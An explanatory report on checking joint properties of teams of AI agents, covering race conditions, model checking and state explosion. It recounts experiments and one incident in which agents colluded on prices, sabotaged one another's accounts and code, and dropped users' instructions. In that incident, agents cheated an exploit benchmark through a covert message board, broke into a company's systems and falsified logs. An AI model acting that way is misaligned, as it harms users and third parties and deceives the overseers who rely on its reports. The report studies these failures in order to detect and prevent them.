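# Who checks the collective: verifying system-wide properties of many AI agents

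## What is a system-wide property, and who could check it?

A system-wide property is a requirement on the joint behavior of a group of agents. Examples are "the team spends no more than 100 in total" and "the sellers do not fix prices between them." Checking any one agent may not show whether such a requirement holds. Computer scientists have studied these requirements since the 1970s, for programs that run at the same time and share memory or exchange messages. The requirements now also apply to teams of AI agents that companies run and that share budgets, files and markets. The verifier is whatever decides whether a property holds, and it can be an agent, a program, a person or a group of agents.

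### Agents, alone and in teams

A language-model agent is a large language model that works in a loop. Under this definition, a model that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps: the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome. Software called the harness keeps the loop going by turning the model's text into actions and the results back into text, and it may pause for a person's approval. Another layer, the scaffold, supplies the tools, such as web access, files and memory.

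*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, defines such a system as two or more participants that can be addressed separately, where what one produces can influence what another does. The influence can come through a message, shared memory, a joint vote or a task that one hands to another. The number of models does not matter, so four agents that run on the same model count as four. Sampling one agent's model ten times and keeping the best answer does not create more agents.

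*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier Gradient Institute report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), gives an ordinary office example in which an HR agent processing a new hire has to coordinate with IT agents that grant access and finance agents that set up payroll. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a larger team of 45 agents, each with its own virtual machine, that used a shared forum to coordinate a search for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects.

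### Traces, safety and liveness

The state of a system is everything relevant about it at one moment, including account balances, each agent's notes and undelivered messages. An action, such as making a payment or sending a message, changes the state. A trace is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run. A specification defines which traces are acceptable, and a system meets it if every trace the system can produce is acceptable.

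A safety property requires that something bad never happens, where "bad" means any forbidden event, dangerous or not. A violation happens at an identifiable point, so a finite trace is enough to show it, and nothing that happens later can repair it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite trace can show a violation of a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen later. For example, "every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. Adding a deadline, such as "within ten minutes", makes it a safety property, because a trace that runs past the deadline without an answer shows a violation.

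Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, carry these notions over to language-model agents. In their running example a user asks for a budget and a $1,000 investment, and a host agent divides the job among a data agent, a planning agent and a transaction agent. (An agent that assigns work to others and combines their results is an orchestrator.) One safety property says that the transaction agent must not invest before the planning agent has calculated the risk. One liveness property says that the user eventually gets a response, which they write in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time:

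AG(request → AF response)

AG means "at every moment of every possible run", and AF means "in every continuation, sooner or later".

### Four agents and one budget

Suppose four purchasing agents, A, B, C and D, share a budget of 100. Each makes one purchase and obeys the rule that it can spend no more than the balance it read. The system-wide property is that total spending stays at or below 100. In the following trace, all four read the balance before any of them pays.

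| Step | Action | Balance | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | A, B, C and D each read the balance | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | A spends 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 6 | B spends 40 | 20 | 80 |
| 7 | C spends 40 | −20 | 120 |
| 8 | D spends 40 | −60 | 160 |

The property fails at step 7, although no agent broke its rule. Each read a balance of 100 and spent 40. If each agent had read the balance and paid before the next began, C and D would have read 20 and bought nothing, and total spending would have stopped at 80.

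Agent *i* reads a balance *bᵢ* and spends *sᵢ*, and its rule requires that *sᵢ* ≤ *bᵢ*. No balance exceeds 100, so the four rules together guarantee only that *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ ≤ 400, but the team needed a bound of 100. The overrun can be detected only by reading the four logs together, because each log contains "read 100, spent 40", which is also what the first agent to spend would log in a run that stayed within that bound.

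Programmers call this fault a race condition, and it occurs in agent software. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 110 reports of missing or broken spending limits from the public issue trackers of agent projects, and 11 of them involve an agent handing work to several others at once. Khan then reproduced the pattern with three agents sharing an unprotected budget of 60 units. Each agent checked the budget, found enough left, and made a model call that used 23 units. The total of 69 broke the limit in all 30 trials. When the program instead locked the budget during each check and reserved the units before the call, the limit held in all 30. The trials were close to deterministic, so they show how the failure happens but not how often it happens in deployed systems. The unprotected version breaks the limit exactly when the three calls together use more than the budget, so a system can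 pass every test under a generous budget and fail once someone tightens it.

Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Franco and Gershenson (2026) proved a version of this in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They call a property compositional if a system has it whenever each of its agents has it alone, and they show that safety, defined as never running a dangerous program, is not compositional. In their example, one agent sends its partner a fixed number and stops. The partner runs a dangerous program if it receives its own secret number, and otherwise does nothing. Both agents are harmless alone, but the pair is dangerous exactly when the two numbers match.

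A list of approved agents therefore can't separate safe pairs from dangerous ones. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four would have to be on the list. But sender 1 and receiver 1 would then both be approved, even though they are dangerous together.

One could fairly object that the receiver in this construction was a bad agent all along, and that a tester who tried every possible message would have caught it. But the objection does not apply to the purchasing agents, because they obey their rule whatever message or balance reaches them, and the total is still wrong.

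### What makes a property joint

The budget is a limit on a shared total, like limits on storage or on requests per minute. Such a property is joint because it concerns a sum, and the verifier needs every term of that sum to check it.

Ordering is hard to check because it depends on the relative timing of different agents' actions. The transaction agent logs when it invests and the planning agent logs when it finishes the risk calculation, but only a common record establishes which came first. The rule that two agents must never edit the same file at once poses the same difficulty.

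Agreement requires the agents to settle on the same value. For example, the four purchasing agents may all have to order from the same supplier. Each agent's choice may be fine on its own, so someone has to compare the choices to find a fault. Agreement usually has a safety part (no two agents ever commit to different suppliers) and a liveness part (all of them eventually commit).

Absence of collusion is harder to check because collusion is a relation between agents. Yang and colleagues distinguish failures that appear only when agents combine, such as the overspent budget, from failures that have no meaning for a single agent, such as collusion. An investigator can study the first kind by removing the other agents and seeing whether the failure disappears, but removing the other sellers from a suspected cartel leaves nothing to test. A single trace may not show whether sellers are colluding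 either, because four sellers with identical prices may be colluding or competing hard. In Anthropic's experiments, agents matched prices to the penny through a public listings board, with no private channel. The verifier may have to compare many runs under different conditions. Computer scientists call a requirement on sets of traces, rather than single traces, a hyperproperty.

Deadlock arises when agents wait for one another in a circle. For example, agent A will not place an order until agent B approves it, and B will not approve anything until A has placed the order. Each wait is reasonable by itself, but together they block both agents. Allegrini and colleagues treat the avoidance of deadlock as part of liveness, since a stuck team never delivers. The classical definitions count it as a safety property, because a state in which everyone is stuck is an identifiable bad state. The classical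 approach is more practical for a verifier, which can look for the circle and report it instead of waiting for an answer that may never come.

### Before, during and after a run

A verifier can check a system at three moments. A proof before deployment covers every trace that a model of the system allows, including traces nobody has thought to test, and only this kind of check can establish a liveness property for infinite runs. But the proof is about the model, so it may not hold for the real system. For example, Allegrini and colleagues require the host agent to call only validated agents and tools, but they assume that the component doing the validating works.

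A runtime monitor is a program that checks a run while it happens. It works on the real system and can block the third purchase before the money leaves, but it has only the trace so far, so it can detect violations of safety properties but not of liveness properties. Judging the run afterwards is too late to stop the payment, but it can draw on the full record and take as long as needed. It suits questions that no simple rule captures, such as whether a negotiation amounted to price-fixing.

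Conventional software testing relies heavily on checks made before release. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) maps 262 papers on the validation of agent systems and lists the testing assumptions that no longer hold for such systems. One is that evidence about components, plus a limited set of integration tests, supports claims about the whole. Another is that correctness can be established before release, even though an agent's behavior can drift afterwards as its memory, software and surroundings change. Only 14 of the 262 papers deal mainly with validity over time, compared with 105 on behavior.

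At any of these moments, a verifier can miss a violation in a bad run or raise a false alarm about a good one. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Khan's locked budget is a small example of this tradeoff. The cost of a call wasn't known in advance, so the program reserved a cautious 31 units for each. Two reservations would have exceeded the limit of 60, so it admitted only one agent out of three. Two calls would actually have cost 46. The program never broke the limit, but every time it refused a second call that would have fit within the budget.

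### Three arrangements for checking

Who, then, could guard the budget of 100?

A reviewing agent is a language-model agent inside the team whose task is to check the others' work. The four purchasing agents submit their plans to it before they pay, and it adds up the planned purchases and sends some plans back. The check depends on the reviewer's arithmetic and judgment, and on the other agents showing it every plan and acting on its objections.

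With a central service, every purchase goes through a component outside the team. This component subtracts 40 from the balance before it releases the money. Only 20 is left by the third request, so that request fails, no matter what balance its agent read earlier.

Under distributed checking, every agent sends its intended purchase to the other three, adds up the four amounts, and pays only if all four agents confirm a total within 100. Here the total is 160, so none of them pays and they all revise their plans. With this method, nobody has to trust a single component with the whole account.

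A central service that only compares each request with the current balance fails the same way the agents do, since four simultaneous requests for 40 would each pass against a balance of 100. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer beneath agents, distinguishes a preliminary check, which rejects requests that cannot fit but sets nothing aside, from a reservation, which records the maximum possible use before the action starts and settles the real amount later. Another solution is to divide the money beforehand into quotas, which are a simple form of contract. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, deducts any allowance that one agent hands to another from the first agent's budget, so that nobody can spend it twice.

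The arrangements differ most in what the verifier can observe. Franco and Gershenson show why this can matter more than how capable the verifier is. Suppose a dangerous program is split into two harmless halves, and one agent runs the first half and sends the result to another agent, which runs the second. A monitor that sees only one of the agents finds nothing wrong, even if it would always recognize the complete program. A monitor with access to both agents has the evidence, although the evidence may still be hard to judge. Yang and colleagues add that a wider view helps to detect failures and trace their origin, but concentrates sensitive information and control in one place.

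Ownership also limits the choice. Reid and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems in which one organization governs every agent, federated systems in which several organizations accept common rules, and open environments with no governing authority. A single owner can require all four purchasing agents to pay through one service. In a federation, the organizations would have to agree to this, and in an open environment there may be nobody who can require it.

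Real systems can mix the arrangements. In Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities, the 45 agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter then decided whether each reported vulnerability was new and valid. The arbiter acted as a central service, but it was a language-model agent like the ones it judged.

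## Do teams of language-model agents break system-wide rules in practice?

Teams of language-model agents have broken system-wide rules in experiments and in at least one large incident. Many of the experiments come from Anthropic's study of August 2026, which also included the 45-agent search for vulnerabilities. In most of them, each agent had a reasonable task and the problem appeared only in the group's behavior. The cases differ in how much a verifier could have learned from a single agent's log, and therefore in how much of the team it would have needed to see.

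### Prices and queues

Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. Each agent paid the same wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximize its own profit. In the textbook version, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers keep slightly undercutting each other until the price falls to about cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny through the public listings board.

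The property that failed was the absence of collusion. With the private channel, one agent's log would have been enough to reveal the failure, because it contains the agreement. Without the channel, the log would contain only matching prices, which could result from either collusion or hard competition. Anthropic calls that result collusion too, but its account doesn't give the price the agents settled on. A shared price of 10.01 would mean they were competing about as hard as the model allows, while 15 would mean they weren't. The version with the private channel is therefore much stronger evidence of collusion.

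The job queue failed in a simpler way. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no way to coordinate. The agents started background programs that asked for a slot 30 times per second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one in 20,500. The rule at issue was a limit on the agents' combined requests. A verifier reading a single log would have seen the rapid requests and might have found them suspicious, but whether 30 per second is too many depends on the system's capacity and on how many other agents are doing the same. If each agent had a quota, a verifier could check compliance from each log separately. These figures come from a single run, so they don't show how often a queue collapses like this.

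Anthropic's explanation is that agents with the same model and similar instructions tend to do the same thing. In an early version of another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared codebase the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better by cooperating, the agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same moment. This is correlated failure, in which several agents fail on the same cases more often than they would if they failed independently. A queue that can handle one greedy user can't handle all its users becoming greedy at once.

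### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In the next experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model a job on the same machine. Each had to translate a Python program into another programming language, but their target languages differed, so at most one could succeed. At first, none of them had information about the others. Anthropic watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

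With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups: one agent locked the others out by force, all but one gave up, all agreed to a truce, or nothing was settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly reached some settlement within two hours.

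The three agents' instructions could not all be satisfied together. No single agent's log shows this, because each contains only one ordinary request, but anyone who compared the three requests would have seen the conflict before the run began. The sabotage is plain in the log of whichever agent committed it. A monitor watching one agent could therefore have caught the bad behavior but not the reason for it, and stopping that agent would have left the other two working against each other.

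The 98% also needs careful interpretation. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out and later reversed this, so a verifier that checked only the final state would have missed the lockout. A truce also did not always give the users what they had asked for. In many of the successful episodes, the agents removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in. But in several episodes with Mythos 5, they instead held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers dropped their own users' instructions. In one of these, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favor Rust.

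### Facts that stay private

A group can also fail without any conflict. In a hidden profile task, the facts everyone knows favor the wrong option, and the right one becomes clear only when members share what each of them alone knows. Anthropic tested this in 400 episodes per model, in which four agents discussed two options in areas such as hiring, investment and property, then voted. The better option won a majority about 85% of the time in groups of Mythos 5 agents, but only 17% to 36% of the time in groups of the other models, less often than if each group had tossed a single coin. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

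The group violated the property that its decision should follow from the evidence it holds. As long as the decisive facts stayed private, no single agent's log would have revealed the failure, because each vote looks correct given the facts that agent had. A verifier that read every message would also have missed it, because those facts weren't in the messages. To detect the failure, the verifier would have needed the four sets of private facts.

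Making agents trust each other more would not help in every task. In another of Anthropic's experiments, one agent made 10 to 15 decisions based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy on route choices stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. More suspicion would have helped in this task, but it would have hurt in the voting task, where the group had to believe a lone dissenter.

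### Organizations that behave worse than one agent

The experiments so far compare what a team did with what it should have done. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares teams with a single agent running the same model. The teams were organizations with managers, specialists and other roles, whose agents communicated by email or through work tickets. To make the comparison fair in the consulting tasks, the researchers gave the single agent the list of roles and asked it to simulate the deliberations.

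In all 12 tasks, a business goal conflicted with an ethical limit. In ten of them, which the researchers based on real enforcement cases by US federal agencies, a consultancy had to write a proposal. One of these proposals was for raising the profits of a regional bank, which a real lender had tried to do through discriminatory lending. In the remaining two tasks, a software team had to write code. One was for a news recommender that had to maximize views, in a dataset where false articles drew more views on average. The other was for a policy for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis at the lowest cost.

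A language model scored the proposals against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how its models should behave. For the software, the researchers counted false articles and missed sepsis cases. With the model Opus 4.1, organizations did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on the seven-point ethics scale for proposals. Part of that lead came from their more frequent refusals, which earned perfect ethics scores, but it was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. The researchers also had people rate 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave organizations 0.38 on average and single agents 0.72, a somewhat smaller gap than the model grader's 0.42 and 0.85.

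Shen and colleagues identify two causes from the transcripts. The first is the division of labor. A manager splits the task, and limits it leaves out of the subtasks tend to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, but those assigned to financial projections or web searches just did their part. In the news task, 30 of 50 single-agent runs combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 team runs relied on a language model with no explicit safeguards.

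The second cause is that objections did not spread. In the consultancy, agents ignored colleagues who raised ethical concerns and then stopped emailing them. In one software run, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximized false articles. The colleague had itself written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without comment. These explanations are plausible, but they are based on reading transcripts. The researchers did not test them, for example by writing the ethical limit into every subtask. The layout of the organization seems to matter less, since neither the hierarchy nor the pattern of contacts changed the result much across 90 sampled organizations of 3 to 16 agents.

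Nothing in the log of the agent that made the financial projections would have looked wrong. But unlike the overspent budget, this failure was visible in a single document, the final proposal, where the human raters found it. A verifier could have found it without watching the team, if it had checked the proposal for the right fault before anyone acted on it.

### Two weeks in a live laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom. In February 2026 they ran six agents for two weeks with email, a chat server, files and a command line, while twenty researchers interacted with the agents and often tried to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to such tools. In most of the eleven main case studies, a person misled a single agent, for example into giving a stranger other people's emails.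 Any test of that agent alone would count this as a failure. A few cases involve several agents.

In one case, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents continued for about an hour, then shut down the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. Every reply followed the instruction, which had no stopping point. Because the exchange ended, it would have been a violation only if the owner had set a time limit or a budget and the agents had exceeded it. Either agent's log would have been enough to check such a limit, because each contains both sides of the conversation.

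Another researcher persuaded an agent to follow a "constitution" kept in an online document that the researcher could still edit. The agent later shared the link with other agents without being told to. The relevant rule is that an agent's instructions should trace back to someone with authority over it. The log of an agent that receives the link shows only a document sent by a fellow agent, so a verifier would have to trace the link back to the first agent to learn that an outsider controls the document.

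In the most instructive case, two agents received an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the email, and one praised the other's agreement as "good redundancy". But both had confirmed the owner's identity by messaging the chat account that was reportedly stolen. Their answer was right because the email was a test. If the account really had been stolen, the thief could have reassured them both. A reviewer could find the circular check in either agent's log, but would need both logs to see that the second agent's opinion added nothing to the first's.

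Shapira and colleagues also report cases that went well. One agent taught another to download research papers, and when the instructions failed on the second agent's machine, the two worked out how their machines differed. Another agent refused every attempt to make it broadcast malicious instructions to other agents. The researchers wanted to show that weaknesses exist, and they did not estimate how often agents fail. They also let untrusted people talk to agents directly, which OpenClaw's security advice warns against.

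### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The largest case arose in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure skill at exploiting software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. The system-wide property was isolation, meaning that no agent's work should depend on another's.

There are two main accounts of the incident. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with a technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them are on the staff of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one is at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The agents discovered that a service they all used for installing software also let them leave notes for one another, and they used it as a message board.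 About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. Roughly 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents' main aim was to cheat on the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. As Wijk and colleagues describe it, the agents wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. Some assigned work to others. Some ran experiments to get information that would help the rest, even though this was likely to ruin their own result. Not all joined in, and OpenAI quotes agents that called the activity unethical and left. But of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% soon took part.

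The agents discussed the board openly in their written reasoning, so a single log would have been enough to show that isolation had failed, but not how many agents there were or how they divided the work. An investigator also could not have trusted every log. Wijk and colleagues, who relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, found that about 7% of them contained falsified tool output in places, though all the instances they saw were small in scale. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters for any verifier that works from transcripts.

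The incident is poor evidence about how well monitors work, because the relevant ones were off. OpenAI has programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it says they did not run on these evaluations, and it had not applied its product safeguards either. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI made the estimate after using the incident to improve its methods for finding this kind of behavior.

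According to OpenAI's technical report, an ordinary security monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity on June 27. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and to the improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Another team had noticed the board in late May. In early July the agents' traffic brought the service down, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which unintentionally erased the board. The leaders in charge of the response did not know what the board meant. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new board the next day. The evidence existed before the attack, but different people held different parts of it, much like the agents in the hidden profile task.

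Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes two other cases. The UK's AI Security Institute found that copies of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. People directed this attack, but it worked much like the dangerous program that Franco and Gershenson split into two harmless halves.

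### How far does the evidence carry?

Agents that each pass their own tests may still break a rule together. The OpenAI incident is weaker evidence for this than its size suggests. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group did not lead well-behaved agents astray. A better test of each agent might have caught the problem. OpenAI later found that on the same kind of task, the tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the ChatGPT product. The incident does show that agents can coordinate on a large scale when nobody has given them a way to. The sabotage in the migration experiment has a similar weakness as evidence, since each saboteur also misbehaved individually. The hidden profile task and the organizations in Shen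 and colleagues' study are better evidence, because most agents there did their own part acceptably.

Most of these settings are also artificial. The experimenters chose the contradictory instructions and arranged the facts so that the obvious answer was wrong. Such experiments can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. Anthropic did, however, model the migration task on behavior it had seen in real use. The failures also depend on agents needing something from one another. In the search for vulnerabilities, where one agent's mistake did not damage another's work, the team of agents found 266, compared with 21 for agents working separately. The team used about four times as much text, and within the same parts of the code the two methods were about equally efficient.

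The agents in these experiments were also much alike. The migration experiment used three copies of one model, and Shen and colleagues deliberately kept the model fixed. *Agents of Chaos* used two models, but the two agents in the hour-long exchange shared one and the two that received the false email shared the other. Anthropic expects agents in real-world use to vary more because their histories and makers will differ. Mixed teams might be less likely to flood a queue all at once, but they might also find it harder to reach a truce. None of these experiments compared mixed teams with uniform ones.

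Newer models often did better, which is the best reason for optimism. Shen and colleagues repeated their tests with Opus 4.5, the successor to Opus 4.1. The table shows the organization's score minus the single agent's, both on a scale from 0 to 1, so a negative ethics figure means the organization behaved less ethically.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
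|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

In two of the three settings, the ethics gap almost vanished, along with most of the organization's business advantage. In the news task, Opus 4.5 improved on its predecessor's behavior by the same amount alone and in a team, so the gap did not change. A developer who had tested only the single agent would have seen the improvement but could not have told whether the gap would almost vanish or stay the same.

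The two OpenAI models in the study, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, showed no consistent gap, but this is not very reassuring. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, so a team had little room to do worse, and teams of GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send properly formatted emails.

Agents can also get better results by avoiding each other. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game in a shared codebase, where their separate changes had to fit together. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few made it into the common version, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes in, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

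## How fast does checking get harder as agents are added?

Each agent added to a team can multiply the number of joint states an exhaustive check has to cover, so the work grows exponentially. Testing a sample of runs takes much less computation, but a few hundred runs would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten thousand. A proof has to cover every run, and model checking is the standard way to produce such a proof automatically.

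### Searching every joint state

A model checker is a program that searches through every joint state a team can reach, where a joint state is the combination of each agent's state and the state of whatever they share. It starts from the initial joint state, finds every joint state that one action could lead to, and repeats this for each new state until there are no more. For a safety property, it looks for a state that violates the property. For a liveness property, it looks for a way the team could run forever, usually by repeating a loop, without the required event happening. If it finds a violation, it can output the sequence of states that shows it, which helps developers find the fault.

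Each of the four purchasing agents sharing the budget of 100 can be in one of four states: it has not read the balance, it has read at least 40 but not paid, it has paid 40, or it has read less than 40 and bought nothing. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations. Only 115 of them can occur, because an agent can't read less than 40 until two others have paid. A computer immediately finds the 13 in which three or four agents have paid and the team is over budget.

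A system of *n* agents with *s* states each has up to *s*ⁿ joint states, so ten agents with ten states each have up to ten billion. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion. *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, gives an efficient search algorithm whose running time is proportional to the size of the graph of joint states, but that graph can grow exponentially with the number of agents. At a million states per second, checking every joint state would take almost three hours for ten agents with ten states each, and about 32 years for fifteen.

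*Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2022) reports how the number of joint states grows in a small model of an election. Each voter votes for one of two candidates, may reveal the vote to a coercer, and waits to see whether the coercer punishes them. Two voters gave 529 joint states, three gave about 12,200, four about 279,000 and five 6.43 million, so each added voter multiplied the number by about 23. With five voters, the check did not finish within two hours on a server with 991 GB of memory. With six, the program could not build the full model in that time.

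### Shortening the search

Symbolic model checking stores a set of states as a logical formula instead of a list. For example, the formula "agent A has paid" covers every joint state in which A has paid, whatever the other agents are doing. A formula takes much less space than a list when the set has a regular pattern. Namjoshi wrote in *Ameliorating the State Explosion Problem* (1998) that the best model checkers of the time could handle at most a few hundred yes-or-no variables. Two hundred such variables already allow about 10⁶⁰ combinations, far too many to list. But some sets have no short formula, and the formula can then be about as large as the list.

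Partial-order reduction skips orderings that make no difference to the result. The four purchasing agents can read the balance in 24 orders before anyone pays, but all 24 lead to the same joint state, so the program needs to follow only one. It has to try both orders of a read and a payment by different agents, because a payment made first changes what the other agent reads. The method therefore saves less work the more often agents affect one another.

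In abstraction, the verifier groups states together and checks the resulting smaller model. It might record only whether the balance is at least 40, not the exact amount. The smaller model allows everything the original does and possibly more, so if it has no bad run, neither does the original. If the verifier finds a bad run, it tests whether the original could produce that run. If not, it splits the groups that caused the false alarm and tries again. This refinement works well when most details are irrelevant to the property, but in the worst case it continues until the verifier has rebuilt the original model.

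Probably no method can eliminate the worst case. Deciding whether a team of finite-state agents can reach a given joint state is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the input size. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves all such problems quickly, although nobody has proved it. Some methods avoid building the whole graph. Contracts let a verifier check agents separately, and a runtime monitor follows only the run that happens, though it may have to reconstruct the joint states from separate logs.

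### Counting agents instead of naming them

If agents are interchangeable, a verifier needs to track only how many are in each state. It makes no difference whether A and B have paid while C and D wait, or the other way round. For the purchasing agents, this reduces the 115 reachable joint states to 19, and the 13 bad ones to 4.

To count the cases in general, draw the *n* agents as dots in a row and use *s* − 1 dividers to separate the states. With four states, the row •• | • | • | means that two agents are in the first state, one is in the second, one is in the third and none is in the fourth. The row has *n* + *s* − 1 positions, and choosing which of them hold the dividers determines the whole arrangement. The number of cases is therefore

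C(*n* + *s* − 1, *s* − 1),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For ten agents with ten states, this gives C(19, 9) = 92,378 cases instead of ten billion. The next table keeps the number of states at ten.

| Agents | Joint states with named agents | Cases when only the counts matter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 55 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 715 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 92,378 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | about 4.3 trillion |
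| 1,200 | 10¹²⁰⁰ | about 1.5 × 10²² |

Doubling a large team now multiplies the cases by roughly 2⁹, or 512, whereas with named agents it squares the number of joint states. That is a huge improvement, but checking a hundred agents at a million cases per second would still take 49 days. The last row has roughly as many agents as used the message board in the OpenAI incident, and checking that many is out of reach even with counting.

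Counting also helps only when many agents share a small set of possible states. With ten agents, it can merge at most 10!, or about 3.6 million, joint states into one, because that is the number of ways to rearrange the agents. If each of the ten had a million possible states, counting would reduce 10⁶⁰ joint states only to about 3 × 10⁵³. The verifier also can't check a rule about particular agents, such as "B never pays before A", from counts alone. It has to track A and B individually and count the rest.

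### Teams of any size

Developers often don't know how many agents will run, because an orchestrator may start more as the work requires. In *Keeping a Crowd Safe*, Esparza (2014) points out that an exhaustive search can settle most questions about any fixed number of finite-state processes, but that a proof of correctness should cover every possible number. Searching each case separately can't provide that proof, because there are infinitely many cases.

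*Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (Apt and Kozen, 1986) proved that checking whether a property holds at every system size is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every such system and property. In the proof, a ring of *n* agents simulates the first *n* steps of an arbitrary computer program. If the program stops, a large enough ring will reach its stopping point, and if it never stops, no ring will. An algorithm that could check all sizes could therefore determine whether any program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

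Very simple agents are enough for this. In Namjoshi's version of the proof, the imitated program has two counters, and each agent stores one bit per counter. A counter's value is the number of agents whose bit for it is on. One agent runs the program and sends commands around the ring. To add one to a counter, the first agent whose bit for it is off turns that bit on. A ring of *n* agents can count only to *n*, so a violation may appear only above some very large size, and checking every ring of up to 1,000 agents can't rule out a failure at 1,001.

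The result rules out a general method, but it leaves room for methods that work on restricted systems. Many of these rely on a cutoff, a team size such that checking teams up to that size settles the question for all larger ones. In 1995, Allen Emerson and Namjoshi found cutoffs for rings of identical agents that pass a token in one direction, where the token carries no information and its holder must eventually pass it on. The cutoff depends on the property:

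| Type of property | Example | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| About each agent | Every waiting agent eventually gets its turn | 2 |
| About neighbors | No two neighbors eat at the same time | 3 |
| About any two agents | No two agents edit the file at the same time | 4 |
| About two neighbors and any other agent | Agents take their turns in ring order | 5 |

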